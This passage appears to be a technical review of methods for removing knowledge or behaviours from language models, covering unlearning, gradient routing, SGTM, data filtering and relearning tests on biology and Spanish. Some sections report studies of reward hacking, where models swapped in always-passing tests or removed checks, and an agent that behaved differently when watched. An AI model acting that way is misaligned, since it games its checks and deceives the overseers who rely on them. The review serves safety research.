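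Other recent methods, like InfLoRA, use orthogonality to control side effects. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) stores activations from earlier forget sets and removes their main directions from each new update, so that a new request doesn't undo an old one. On the TOFU and RWKU benchmarks, this preserved more general ability without weakening forgetting. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) protects legitimate knowledge that lies close to hazardous knowledge. It uses the weight update BAP, where P removes from the layer's input the directions that the legitimate knowledge uses. These constraints limit what unlearning disturbs, but they don't affect whether the forgotten knowledge is still in the weights.

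### Moving corrupted data into new neurons

Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM), the method that Schoepf and colleagues propose, also adds parameters to a trained network, but it uses them to hold what the network should lose. They designed it for cases where someone has found only some of the corrupted training images. Retraining on the rest would teach the network the same errors again. REM has four steps:

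1. Add new neurons with random weights to each layer.
2. Train the original part of the network to stop giving the corrupted labels for the known corrupted images, without using any other data.
3. Repair the damage by training the enlarged network on all the data, including corrupted images that nobody has found. Each image uses the whole original network but only some of the new neurons. The known corrupted images all share one set of new neurons, and every other image gets a random set.
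4. Delete the new neurons.

For step 2, REM uses negative preference optimisation (NPO), an existing unlearning method, and keeps applying it to the original part during step 3. Since the original part can no longer easily learn the corruption, the shared new neurons learn it instead. The hope is that these neurons will also learn the corruption from undiscovered corrupted images, an effect similar to absorption in gradient routing.

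The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 corrupted training images. The results are averages over three kinds of corruption and ten cases in which 10% to 100% of the corrupted images were known. "Healed" is the percentage of corrupted images that the network classifies correctly after treatment, and "utility" is its accuracy on clean test images.

| Method | Healed | Utility | Combined score |
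|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 | 73.4 |
| NPO alone | 64.8 | 87.6 | 56.4 |
| Retraining without the known corrupted images | 53.6 | 90.5 | 48.5 |
| No treatment | 35.3 | 89.9 | 31.7 |

In one run with a visual trigger, about half of the corrupted images had been identified for REM. At the start, the network assigned 99% of the images with the trigger to the attacker's class. By the end, the original part of the network, without the new neurons, did so for about 10%, the rate expected by chance. The network still responded to the trigger when the new neurons were attached.

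Ablations by Schoepf and colleagues suggest that redirection accounts for a small part of the gain, although they call it essential. When they replaced redirection with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain data and still applied NPO, the combined score was 69.8. Redirection added another 3.6 points. Most of the improvement over NPO alone therefore came from repairing the network while continuing to suppress the corruption.

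Detaching a LoRA unlearning adapter restores the knowledge, because the adapter contains the suppression. Deleting REM's new neurons has the opposite effect, because they contain the corruption. However, the remaining weights also contained the corruption before NPO changed them, and deleting the new neurons doesn't alter those weights. If NPO only hid the old association, they may still contain it.

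## Gradient routing: choosing during training where data may change the weights

Gradient routing acts while the network is learning, whereas REM starts with a network that has already learned the corruption. The developer directs the weight updates from unwanted material to a part of the network set aside for it, then deletes that part after training. Cloud and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 and tested it on small image models, language models with up to 0.7 billion weights, and an agent in a grid world.

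### The routed derivative

Backpropagation treats a network as a graph. Each node is a value that the network computes, such as a neuron's output, and an edge runs from node v to node u if the network uses v directly to compute u. Gradient routing gives each edge a number α, which can differ from one data point to the next. It then works back from the loss L and computes a modified derivative D for every node:

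D(v) = Σᵤ α(v, u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v, with D(L) = 1

The sum covers every node u that uses v. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 blocks the gradient along its edge. A negative α reverses it, so the update pushes the weights behind that edge towards a higher loss.

In practice, Cloud and colleagues mask only the outputs of a few layers, and they use one mask for each group of data instead of one for each data point. This takes a single line of code:

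```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

Here act is the layer's output, and detach() returns the same numbers but makes backpropagation treat them as constants. The forward pass therefore doesn't change, and only the first term passes a gradient back. The extra arithmetic is negligible compared with the layer's matrix multiplication.

Suppose a network computes y = (a + b)x, where one neuron outputs ax and the other outputs bx. Both weights start at 0, the input is 1 and the correct answer is 1. With a squared-error loss, the gradient at the output is −2. One update with a learning rate of 0.1 does the following:

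```
mask for (a, b)    gradients for a and b    weights after the update
(1, 1)                 -2,  -2                  0.2,   0.2
(1, 0)                 -2,   0                  0.2,   0
(1, -0.75)             -2,   1.5                0.2,  -0.15
```

The mask determines which neuron learns from the example, but both neurons still help compute the answer. The developer also picks the neurons in advance, whereas PackNet and Piggyback leave that choice to the algorithm.

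A mask on a neuron's output restricts only the weights that lead into the neuron. The weights that carry its output to the next layer still get their full gradient, so forget data can change them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of the weaknesses of the original method.

### An encoding in two halves

An autoencoder compresses an image into a few numbers, called an encoding, and reconstructs the image from them. Cloud and colleagues trained one on handwritten digits, with an encoding of 32 numbers. They routed digits 0 to 4 to one half of the encoding and digits 5 to 9 to the other. They then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all the digits from the second half alone. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 on digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 on digits 0 to 4. It produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

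This result also depended on a training loss that heavily penalized large numbers in the encoding. Without such penalties, the decoder's errors on the two groups of digits were about equal. An autoencoder trained only on digits 5 to 9, with no penalties, produced an encoding from which a decoder could reconstruct digits 0 to 4 just as accurately. Leaving data out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that a network cannot represent it. The same approach also split the features of an image classifier with 100 classes, but the classifier's accuracy fell significantly.

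### Expand, Route, Ablate

The main removal experiment used a language model with 28 million weights and 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that contained "tree", "forest", "woodland" or one of their plurals, about 20% of the total. The procedure, called Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA), has three steps:

1. Expand: add 64 neurons with random weights to the fully connected part of each of the first five layers. The model has eight layers.
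2. Route: train the whole model from scratch on all the stories. For words in labelled forget stories, multiply the gradients that reach the original neurons of those five layers by a number that is usually below 1. The new neurons get the full gradient from every story.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune the model very briefly on 64 retain stories to repair the damage. One or two updates were usually enough.

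The multiplier depends on how much more common a word is in forget stories than in the others. These are some of the values, worked out from the published settings:

| Word | Uses per 10,000 words, forget stories | Uses per 10,000 words, other stories | Gradient multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| tree | 99.5 | 0.0 | −0.75 |
| bird | 73.1 | 18.7 | 0.27 |
| flew | 10.3 | 3.6 | 0.67 |
| mom | 23.4 | 38.2 | 0.99 |

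For "tree", the original neurons therefore learn in the wrong direction, while the new neurons learn normally. The masks cover only the fully connected neurons in five layers, so forget stories can still change the attention blocks and the last three layers.

Cloud and colleagues also trained a control model with the extra neurons but no routing. Deleting those neurons had a negligible effect, so the rise in forget loss after deletion in the routed model must come from routing, not from removing 320 neurons.

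### What happens when labels are missing

The baselines for ERA were data filtering, RMU and DEMix. DEMix, a design from 2021, gives each layer two fully connected blocks, called experts, one for labelled forget stories only and the other for everything else. Ablation deletes the forget expert.

The researchers varied the share of forget stories that had a label. Unlabelled forget stories counted as retain stories, so filtering left them in the training data. After applying each method, the researchers measured how much the forget loss had risen. They then retrained the model on 64 forget stories, took the lowest forget loss it reached, and compared that with the loss before unlearning.

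When any labels were missing, ERA raised the forget loss more than the other methods did, including filtering, both before and after retraining. DEMix failed completely in these conditions, since ablation lowered its forget loss. Its retain expert had trained on the unlabelled forget stories along with a much larger set of other stories, so it predicted forget stories better than the forget expert did.

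When every forget story was labelled, the methods ranked differently. RMU produced the highest forget loss before retraining, which then undid most of the increase. Filtering was the most resistant to retraining. After retraining, ERA did about as well as RMU once the researchers corrected for the general damage ERA does. Applying RMU after ERA worked better than either method alone.

ERA also raised the loss on retain stories, in proportion to how much data it had routed. The increase is therefore largest for developers with the best labels, who are also the ones for whom filtering works well. Sample stories from models trained for longer show how the two methods differ. Given an opening about a big oak tree, the filtered model wrote fluently about a character called Bob who goes shopping for thread, but its story showed no understanding of what an oak tree was. The ERA model produced broken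 sentences, one of which put squirrels on a branch. On an unrelated opening, the ERA model's stories were mostly sensible, with an occasional garbled phrase. There are only two samples per prompt, but they suggest that ERA and filtering produce different models.

Retraining on 64 stories is also a light test. The researchers cut each story off at 256 tokens, so the full set contains at most 16,384. The test gives little evidence of how much someone could recover with more data and longer training.

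### Twenty words about viruses

Cloud and colleagues trained the larger language model, which had 0.7 billion weights, on about 13 billion tokens of educational web pages and half of the WMDP-bio forget set, a collection of biology texts that accompanies the WMDP benchmark. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, including "COVID", "RNA", "virus", "bacteria" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. For those tokens, the multiplier for the other neurons in these layers was nearly zero. All other tokens trained the whole network as usual, even those in sentences about viruses.

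After training, they deleted the 640 neurons, repaired the model with 32 updates on general web pages, and then retrained it for 20 updates on two texts from the forget set. The table gives the lowest loss during retraining, measured on text that the model had not seen. The original losses were calculated from the published differences.

| Text | Original | After ablation | After repair and retraining |
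|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-bio forget set | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| The same, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General web pages | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

Cloud and colleagues interpret the last column as successful removal because the loss rose almost six times as much on virology as on general text. The second row supports part of their interpretation, because the loss on the other tokens would hardly have changed if routing had only made the model avoid the 20 chosen tokens.

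The middle column is less favourable because ablation alone hurt general text more than virology. The 640 neurons were therefore not simply specialised in virology. General text had trained them throughout, and the rest of the network relied on them. The damage became selective only after the repair, which used general web pages and so could be expected to restore performance on general text first. Some of the gap between 0.182 and 0.032 may come from the choice of repair data rather than from routing. Putting an unrouted model through the same ablation and repair would help separate the two explanations, as the control did for the story model.

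The effect is also modest. A loss increase of 0.182 raises perplexity by 20%, compared with 3% for the increase on general text. Without a filtered model for comparison, we can't tell how much of the virology knowledge that 20% represents. The result suggests that routing a handful of words can affect a whole subject.

### Absorption

In the story experiment, unlabelled forget stories could change every weight in the model, yet ERA raised the forget loss more than filtering did. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption, in which routing labelled data to a region creates features there that are also useful for related data. On an unlabelled example, those features are active in the forward pass and improve the prediction. The remaining error is small, so the rest of the network gets only a weak training signal to learn the same thing.

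The network y = (a + b)x shows how this works. The weight a represents the region set aside for forget data, and b represents the rest of the network. The skill to be removed is producing 1 for an input of 1. Labelled data comes first and trains only a, which reaches 0.8 while b stays at 0. Unlabelled data then trains both weights. They receive the same gradient, so each makes up half of the remaining error of 0.2, and a ends at 0.9 and b at 0.1.

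```
                                   a      b     output once a is gone
routing, then unlabelled data     0.9    0.1          0.1
no routing                        0.5    0.5          0.5
filtering                          -     1.0          1.0
```

Without routing, both weights start at 0 and end at 0.5. A filtered network has no region set aside, so b rises to 1 as the network learns the whole skill from the examples that the filter missed. In DEMix, b also rises to 1, because an unlabelled example passes only through the retain expert and a contributes nothing to the output. Absorption therefore needs the shared forward pass.

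Labelled and unlabelled examples are normally mixed together. If a share u of the forget data has no label, b learns at u times the speed of a and ends at u/(1 + u). With half the labels missing, b ends at 0.33, and with a tenth missing it ends at 0.09.

The same arithmetic shows a risk in ERA's negative multipliers. With full labelling and a multiplier of −0.75, every update that adds 0.2 to a takes 0.15 from b, so the output reaches 1 only when a is 4 and b is −3. Deleting a then leaves an output of −3 and a squared error of 16, whereas a network that had never learned the skill would have an error of 1. The forget loss would be high because b had learned to oppose a, not because the skill was absent. Cloud and colleagues had the same worry, which they call an internal tug of war, but their preliminary measurements suggest otherwise. Compared with a filtered model, ERA models had a higher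 loss on forget words that were not routed and a lower loss on those that were, whereas active suppression should have raised the loss most on the routed words.

### What the two-weight model leaves out

In the toy network, labelled and unlabelled data teach exactly the same skill, but real unlabelled data also contains things that the labelled data lacks. For example, the set-aside region would have no features for the facts in a text about an unfamiliar virus, so the rest of the network could learn those facts.

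The toy model also makes filtering look worse than it is. In it, b reaches 1 even if the filter misses only one example, as long as training repeats that example often enough. A real model that sees a tenth of the forget data learns less than one that sees all of it. The toy model also has no weight decay, which shrinks large weights faster than small ones. With decay, continued training on unlabelled data would slowly move the skill from a to b.

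Retain data is also missing. In ERA, it trains the set-aside neurons along with the rest of the model, which is one reason ablating them damages general performance.

Finally, a and b always split an update equally, so b learns little only because the error is small. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect inoculation. It uses absorption for a second effect, in which the set-aside region takes a larger share of each update because it already has relevant features. The toy network cannot show absorption because its split is always equal.

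The 2024 evidence for absorption is suggestive. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single entry of the vector that passes from layer to layer. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which they had not routed. But names of American states tend to have similar representations in language models even without routing. The result shows that the entry represents something broader than one word, but removal also requires that the network not learn the same thing elsewhere, which the result doesn't show.

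### Isolating memorised text

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), none of whom co-wrote the original paper, tested the idea on a different problem in *Memorization Sinks*. They wanted to stop language models from memorising passages that appear many times in the training data. They trained a model on 20,000 stories that appeared once and 100 stories that appeared 128 times each. In each layer, the repeated stories could change only a group of memorisation neurons, and the other stories could change only the remaining neurons.

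The routed model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and ended with a much higher loss on new stories, even with no neurons deleted. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to the lack of neurons that learn from all the data, since repeated stories also teach grammar and vocabulary. Deleting the memorisation neurons made the model even worse, and the damage grew as training went on.

They call the cause of this second problem co-adaptation, and it follows from the same arithmetic as absorption. Suppose the skill in the two-weight network is ordinary grammar, which both groups of stories teach. If the repeated stories bring a to 0.8, the output is correct once the other stories raise b to 0.2. Deleting a then removes most of the grammar. When the set-aside neurons supply a skill first, the shared forward pass keeps the rest of the network from learning it, whether the skill is unwanted or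 useful.

This was not a replication of ERA, which lets retain data train every neuron and repairs the model after ablation. The target was also harder to separate, because the repeated stories resembled all the others. Still, the large drop in performance on general text in the virology experiment fits the explanation.

Ghosal and colleagues then propose their own method, MemSinks, which masks the forward pass rather than the gradients. In their story model, 70% of the fully connected neurons are active for every story. The other 30% form a pool, and each story has an identifier that switches on its own selection from the pool, which is the same at every repetition. The shared neurons pick up some of a story's exact wording, but MemSinks relies on catastrophic forgetting to remove it, as training on other stories overwrites it before the next repetition. The story's own pool neurons keep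 the wording because most other stories leave them switched off.

After the researchers deleted the whole pool, the model's loss on new stories was close to that of an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories, which an ordinary model had memorised almost perfectly, rose to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. In a test on a larger model with 1.7 billion weights, deletion closed at least half the gap between the loss on memorised text and the loss on new text. The method still worked when up to 10% of repetitions had wrong identifiers, but it isolated the text much less well at 50%. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that topic labels could replace the identifiers, which would bring MemSinks closer to capability removal. They had not tested this, or whether an attacker could still extract the memorised text.

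### Routing behaviour in reinforcement learning

In the third application in the 2024 paper, an agent moved around a grid of 25 squares, two of which, a diamond and a ghost, ended the episode. The agent was supposed to reach the diamond and avoid the ghost, but its trainers could see which one it had reached in only some episodes. Cloud and colleagues gave the agent two experts and routed the visible diamond episodes to one and the visible ghost episodes to the other. They rewarded both outcomes equally and switched off the ghost expert at the end of training. With 5% oversight, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight. An agent that lost reward for visible visits to the ghost learned to avoid it when watched and to go there otherwise.

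Ward and colleagues extended gradient routing to much larger models. Their method, GRAFT, freezes a pretrained language model and adds a retain adapter and a forget adapter, both made of new neurons. A monitor checks answers for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, at double strength, while all other answers update both adapters. In some additional training, only the retain adapter is active, so that the model learns to work without the forget adapter.

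In one experiment, an 8-billion-weight model solved number puzzles and returned both a solution and the test that checked it. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, which the monitor caught, or in two other ways that the monitor missed. Penalising flagged answers ended the first kind of cheating, but the model then removed one of the test's checks in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, the full model used the always-passing test in up to 38% of answers. Deleting the forget adapter cut cheating of every kind almost to zero, and the model then solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. A model trained with an identical set-up but no routing still cheated in about 22% of answers.

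This result supports routing but does not test absorption. The kinds of cheating that the monitor missed never spread during training, apparently because the fake test already earned full reward. In some smaller experiments with a 135-million-weight model, undetected cheating persisted, and GRAFT still reduced it. But Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, and in exploratory runs the size of the gradients did not clearly separate the two adapters.

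The largest test of GRAFT used a 32-billion-weight model fine-tuned on recorded solutions to programming tasks. Half of the solutions were hacks, and a fifth of those hacks had labels. When prompted to cheat, the GRAFT model did so on none of 99 tasks. The model before fine-tuning and a model trained on perfectly filtered data both cheated on roughly 30%, and a model with the two adapters but no routing cheated on roughly 80%. Each method had only one run. Without the prompt to cheat, most methods produced little cheating and the differences were unclear.

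GRAFT's score of zero is lower than the score perfect filtering achieved, so GRAFT did more than prevent the model from learning from the hacks. The frozen weights, which belong to a model that can cheat when told to, were still there, but the model's response to the instruction changed. Cloud and colleagues distinguish between a capability, the processing that a behaviour requires, and a disposition, the processing that determines whether the behaviour occurs. GRAFT appears to remove a disposition, which is useful but falls short of removing a capability.

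### A second test of missing labels

Roland and colleagues have since applied gradient routing to several removable modules in one model. Shilov and colleagues tested the 2024 claim about labels most directly, although Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler worked on both papers. They trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. With filtering, leaving even a few Spanish stories unlabelled sharply lowered the forget loss. With the 2024 version of gradient routing, the loss fell more slowly as more stories went unlabelled, as it had in the story experiment. Gradient measurements in a revised version of the method also fit absorption, since unlabelled Spanish stories mainly changed the weights set aside for Spanish.

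In the 2024 version, this again came with a higher loss on the text it was meant to retain. The revised version had a lower retain loss and a higher forget loss at every level of labelling the researchers tried.

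## Selective gradient masking: removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Filtering would be the simplest way to keep a capability out of a model if a developer could label every unwanted document correctly. The case for gradient routing depends on labels being incomplete or wrong. Shilov and colleagues designed selective gradient masking (SGTM), a version of gradient routing, for uncertain labels, and tested it by removing Spanish from a model trained on children's stories and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

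### How good labels are in practice

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on web text after removing documents related to biological threats. Their first filter, a blocklist, flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. In a test set, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision).

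The blocklist was probably even less precise on ordinary web pages. O'Brien and colleagues used a large language model to check about 75,000 flagged web documents, and it classified only 11% as hazardous, so a developer who relied on the blocklist alone would discard mostly harmless text. The blocklist flagged 8.4% of the documents in the main training data. A second filter, a small language model that checks the flagged documents, could cut the share removed to 0.9%, but a more lenient filter also lets more hazardous documents through.

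Even with these imprecise labels, filtering worked well. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and on a test of general knowledge. The multiple-choice scores leave out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the next column, the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare the options. Those scores leave out only the questions that don't work in this form. Guessing would score 25% in every column.

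| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist, plus the second filter in the last stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of papers on hazardous biology, more than ten times as much as models treated with post-hoc methods. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can fine-tune a model at all could easily run more steps, but they expect good training data to be harder to get, since creating the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000.

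### Three groups of data

SGTM sets aside a few attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) and a few fully connected neurons in every layer. The weights of these parts are the forget weights, and all the others are the retain weights. The developer then sorts the training data into three groups:

| Data | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | Whole network | Forget weights only |
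| Labelled retain data | Forget weights set to zero | Retain weights only |
| Unlabelled data | Whole network | All weights |

After training, the developer sets the forget weights to zero permanently.

The developer puts only documents with trusted labels in the labelled groups and everything else in the unlabelled group, which can hold most of the data. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unlabelled group held 90% of the non-biology articles. SGTM relies on absorption to direct what the model learns from any forget data in this group towards the forget weights.

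The retain group trains the rest of the network to work without the forget weights. This addresses what Ghosal and colleagues called co-adaptation, in which the network comes to rely on neurons that the developer will delete. Cloud and colleagues had to repair their models after deletion, but SGTM has no repair step.

### Masking weights instead of activations

The 2024 version of gradient routing blocks gradients at the outputs of neurons. SGTM instead computes every gradient as usual, then sets the retain weights' gradients to zero before the update. A small network shows why the difference matters. Its first layer computes h = ax, its second layer has two neurons with outputs ch and dh, and its final output is y = u(ch) + v(dh). The forget weights are a, c and u, and the retain weights are d and v.

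If every weight and the input are 1, the output is 2. Suppose the correct answer is 1, so that the squared-error gradient at the output is 2. A forget example then gives these gradients:

```
                                   forget weights     retain weights
                                    a     c     u        d     v
ordinary training                   4     2     2        2     2
block the gradient at dh            2     2     2        0     2
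zero the gradients of d and v       4     2     2        0     0
```

Blocking the gradient at dh stops d from learning but still lets v learn from the forget data. It also halves the gradient for a, because half of the error signal would have reached a through d. Zeroing the gradients of d and v avoids both problems.

Shilov and colleagues compared the two versions on Wikipedia. The 2024 version finished with losses on biology and on other text similar to those of a filtered model that was 20% of the way through training. SGTM did far better, but it also masks every layer, so the difference doesn't come only from the type of mask. In another run, they let forget data update the weights that carry each neuron's output onwards, like v in the example. This model learned general text better, but its trade-off between keeping general knowledge and forgetting biology was worse.

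### How much unlabelled Spanish leaks

For the bilingual test, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 fully connected neurons in each layer of their 64-million-weight model. The training data had 466 million tokens of English stories and 718 million tokens of Spanish translations. To imitate a classifier that misses some forget data, they moved some Spanish stories into the unlabelled group.

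With only 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than filtering at every level of English loss, and it came close to a filter with perfect labels. SGTM learned English more slowly, and its final English loss was about what the filtered model had reached after 80% of training. The researchers also varied how often the labels missed Spanish stories and wrongly flagged English ones. Filtering matched SGTM's forgetting only when the labels caught every Spanish story.

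They then measured how much the retain weights had learned from unlabelled Spanish. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, which showed how much Spanish it took to reach each level of Spanish loss. This gives a measure called leakage:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same Spanish loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens that SGTM trained on)

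When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, its Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.0067, so about 150 unlabelled tokens had the same effect on the remaining network as one token in ordinary training. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from every Spanish story the filter misses.

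Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 in the 64-million-weight model when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues also tested smaller models, down to 8 million weights, and found that leakage fell consistently as models grew. They suggest that SGTM may work even better in larger models. But they trained the larger models on more text, so the trend could come from the amount of data as well as model size.

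The leakage figures may also be too low. Deleting weights can make a model assign Spanish words extremely low probabilities, which raises the loss even if the model still knows some Spanish. For most of their results, Shilov and colleagues corrected this after deletion by training one adjustment for each token in the vocabulary. They left the correction out when measuring leakage, to make models of different sizes easier to compare.

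### Gradient evidence for absorption

To see why so little leaked, Shilov and colleagues ran new stories, without any masks, through an SGTM model they had trained with every Spanish story labelled. They measured the gradients for the two sets of weights and divided the size of each gradient by the size of the weights, which gives the proportional change that a story would cause.

Spanish stories had a stronger proportional effect on the forget weights than on the retain weights, and the reverse was true for English stories. Spanish stories also affected the forget weights much more than English stories did. This supports absorption, since no mask was applied to the Spanish stories.

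The retain weights, however, responded almost as strongly to Spanish as to English. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the low leakage, and suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. The measurements come from the end of training, when the two regions had already specialised, so they don't show where unlabelled Spanish would be learned early in training. Leakage is more direct evidence because it measures what the remaining network can do after deletion.

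### Biology in Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on a Wikipedia dataset of 3.7 billion tokens. Wikipedia's own classifier scores each article on 64 topics, and they labeled each article with its highest-scoring topic. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, SGTM reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 fully connected neurons for biology articles.

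The researchers added no artificial labelling errors, because the labels already had gaps. An article on a disease, for example, may explain how cells work but be labelled as medicine. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones saw more of the remaining text.

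At any given loss on general text, or on neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, SGTM had a higher biology loss than either filter. The results were similar when the topic to remove was military history and warfare. The higher biology loss came from moderate increases across many words rather than from a few words that the model could no longer predict at all.

To make the final losses easier to interpret, Shilov and colleagues converted them into training compute. They trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted a curve to the losses to find how much compute an unfiltered model needs to reach a given loss. A penalty of 95% means that an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with 5% of the compute.

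| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else. Filtering has negative penalties on general text because the removed articles were replaced with more general ones. For SGTM, the paper gives a penalty of 5% in its results but 6% in its introduction. The 99% for biology is also approximate. It lies outside the range of the curve because the smallest of the four models used nearly 2% of the largest one's compute.

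The middle column is the best argument for SGTM. The SGTM model learned medicine, chemistry and environmental science better than the strictly filtered model, yet its biology loss was higher. It trained on articles about those subjects, but apparently much of the biology in them stayed out of the retain weights. A filter cannot do this because it either keeps or removes a whole article.

However, much of the biology penalty existed before the deletion. The SGTM model already had a penalty of 85% with its forget weights in place. Biology articles could train only a small part of the network, so the model never learned the subject well. SGTM in this form therefore works partly like a filter, by limiting what the model learns from labelled articles.

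This is a drawback for a developer who wants one training run to produce a full model for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else. Shilov and colleagues tried a looser set-up, which reserved more neurons and also let biology articles update some shared weights. The biology penalty was then 30% before deletion and 88% after. The full model was much more useful, but the restricted one retained more biology than a model trained on filtered data.

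### Relearning biology

Shilov and colleagues next fine-tuned all the weights of each model on equal amounts of biology and other text. They counted how many steps it took for the biology loss to fall to that of the unfiltered model:

| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied to the unfiltered model | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
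| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The whole dataset contains about 137 million biology tokens. The SGTM model needed two thirds of that amount to catch up, while the RMU model needed about a tenth. Since the SGTM model relearned biology no faster than the filtered models, the test gives no sign that it kept more biology than they did.

The SGTM model had a slightly higher loss on general text, which might by itself have slowed its relearning. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training, whose general loss roughly matched SGTM's. The SGTM model still took about as many steps to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, and its biology loss stayed above the strictly filtered model's for about the first 100 steps. Its higher general loss therefore doesn't seem to explain the slow relearning.

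But the same check weakens the case for SGTM over filtering. SGTM's biology loss started higher than the weak filter's, fell faster at first and then followed the same curve. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM had removed some of the biology only superficially. SGTM had little lasting advantage over the weak filter under sustained fine-tuning, and its loss on the text it was meant to keep was higher.

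The number of tokens needed for relearning also depends heavily on the test. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical documents, which held 20% of the tokens, from a set of educational web pages and trained a model with about 1 billion weights on the rest. The model then needed only 100,000 tokens of research text from PubMed, a medical database, to match an unfiltered model's loss on such text. Part of this improvement may come from style, because fine-tuning on research papers teaches a model their style as well as their content. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the learning rate that made relearning fastest.

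Applying RMU to the filtered model raised the requirement only to 150,000 tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's own method interleaves ordinary training with updates that raise the loss on some of the removed medical documents. It raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Training can therefore provide more resistance than a filtered model has. Glarou and Jaggi did not include SGTM in their comparison.

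### Small models and tidy errors

Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept. Their models are far smaller than the ones people worry about, and too small to get meaningful results on tests such as WMDP, so they measured loss, which may not reflect whether a model can help someone carry out a dangerous task. Biology also made up nearly 4% of the training text, probably more than hazardous material would in practice. Later work has used larger models. Ward and colleagues report that the largest model previously trained with gradient routing had 5 billion weights, and the AI company Anthropic reports that deleting a module in its later method, GRAM, removed a capability about as well as leaving the relevant data out of training.

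The labelling errors in the bilingual test were also convenient because they were random. The unlabelled Spanish stories were much like the labelled ones, so features learned from one group would help with the other. Ward and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic blind spots, where a monitor misses a whole type of case. A biology classifier could easily have such blind spots. O'Brien and colleagues worried that theirs would miss biology knowledge in lecture transcripts or exam questions, because their expert-labelled documents were almost all scientific papers. They added rewritten versions of the papers to reduce this risk. The Wikipedia labels probably have some systematic errors too, but Shilov and colleagues did not measure how well SGTM handles them.

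Filtering doesn't stop a model from using knowledge that someone puts in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness, because a model that has lost its knowledge of biology can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking, a post-hoc method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text, stopped the model from using the abstract this way, but it failed when the researchers also fine-tuned the model on hazardous biology.

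## GRAM: removable modules compared with LoRA branches and filtered models

SGTM produces one full model and one restricted model. A company with several kinds of customer might want more versions, such as one with virology knowledge for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and one with cybersecurity knowledge for network defenders. Filtering requires a separate training run for each combination of subjects. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* gave this as a reason to prefer routing.

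Roland and colleagues, most of whom work at AE Studio, developed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to get every combination from a single training run. Their 2026 paper compares GRAM with filtered models and with LoRA adapters of the same size as GRAM's modules, so it is the most direct test so far of adapters against gradient routing.

### A core and its modules

GRAM adds neurons to the fully connected part of every layer. The main block of neurons is the core. Beside it is a much smaller block, called a module, for each subject that the developer may want to remove. For an input x, the combined output is

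h = core(x) + Σᵢ tᵢ · moduleᵢ(x)

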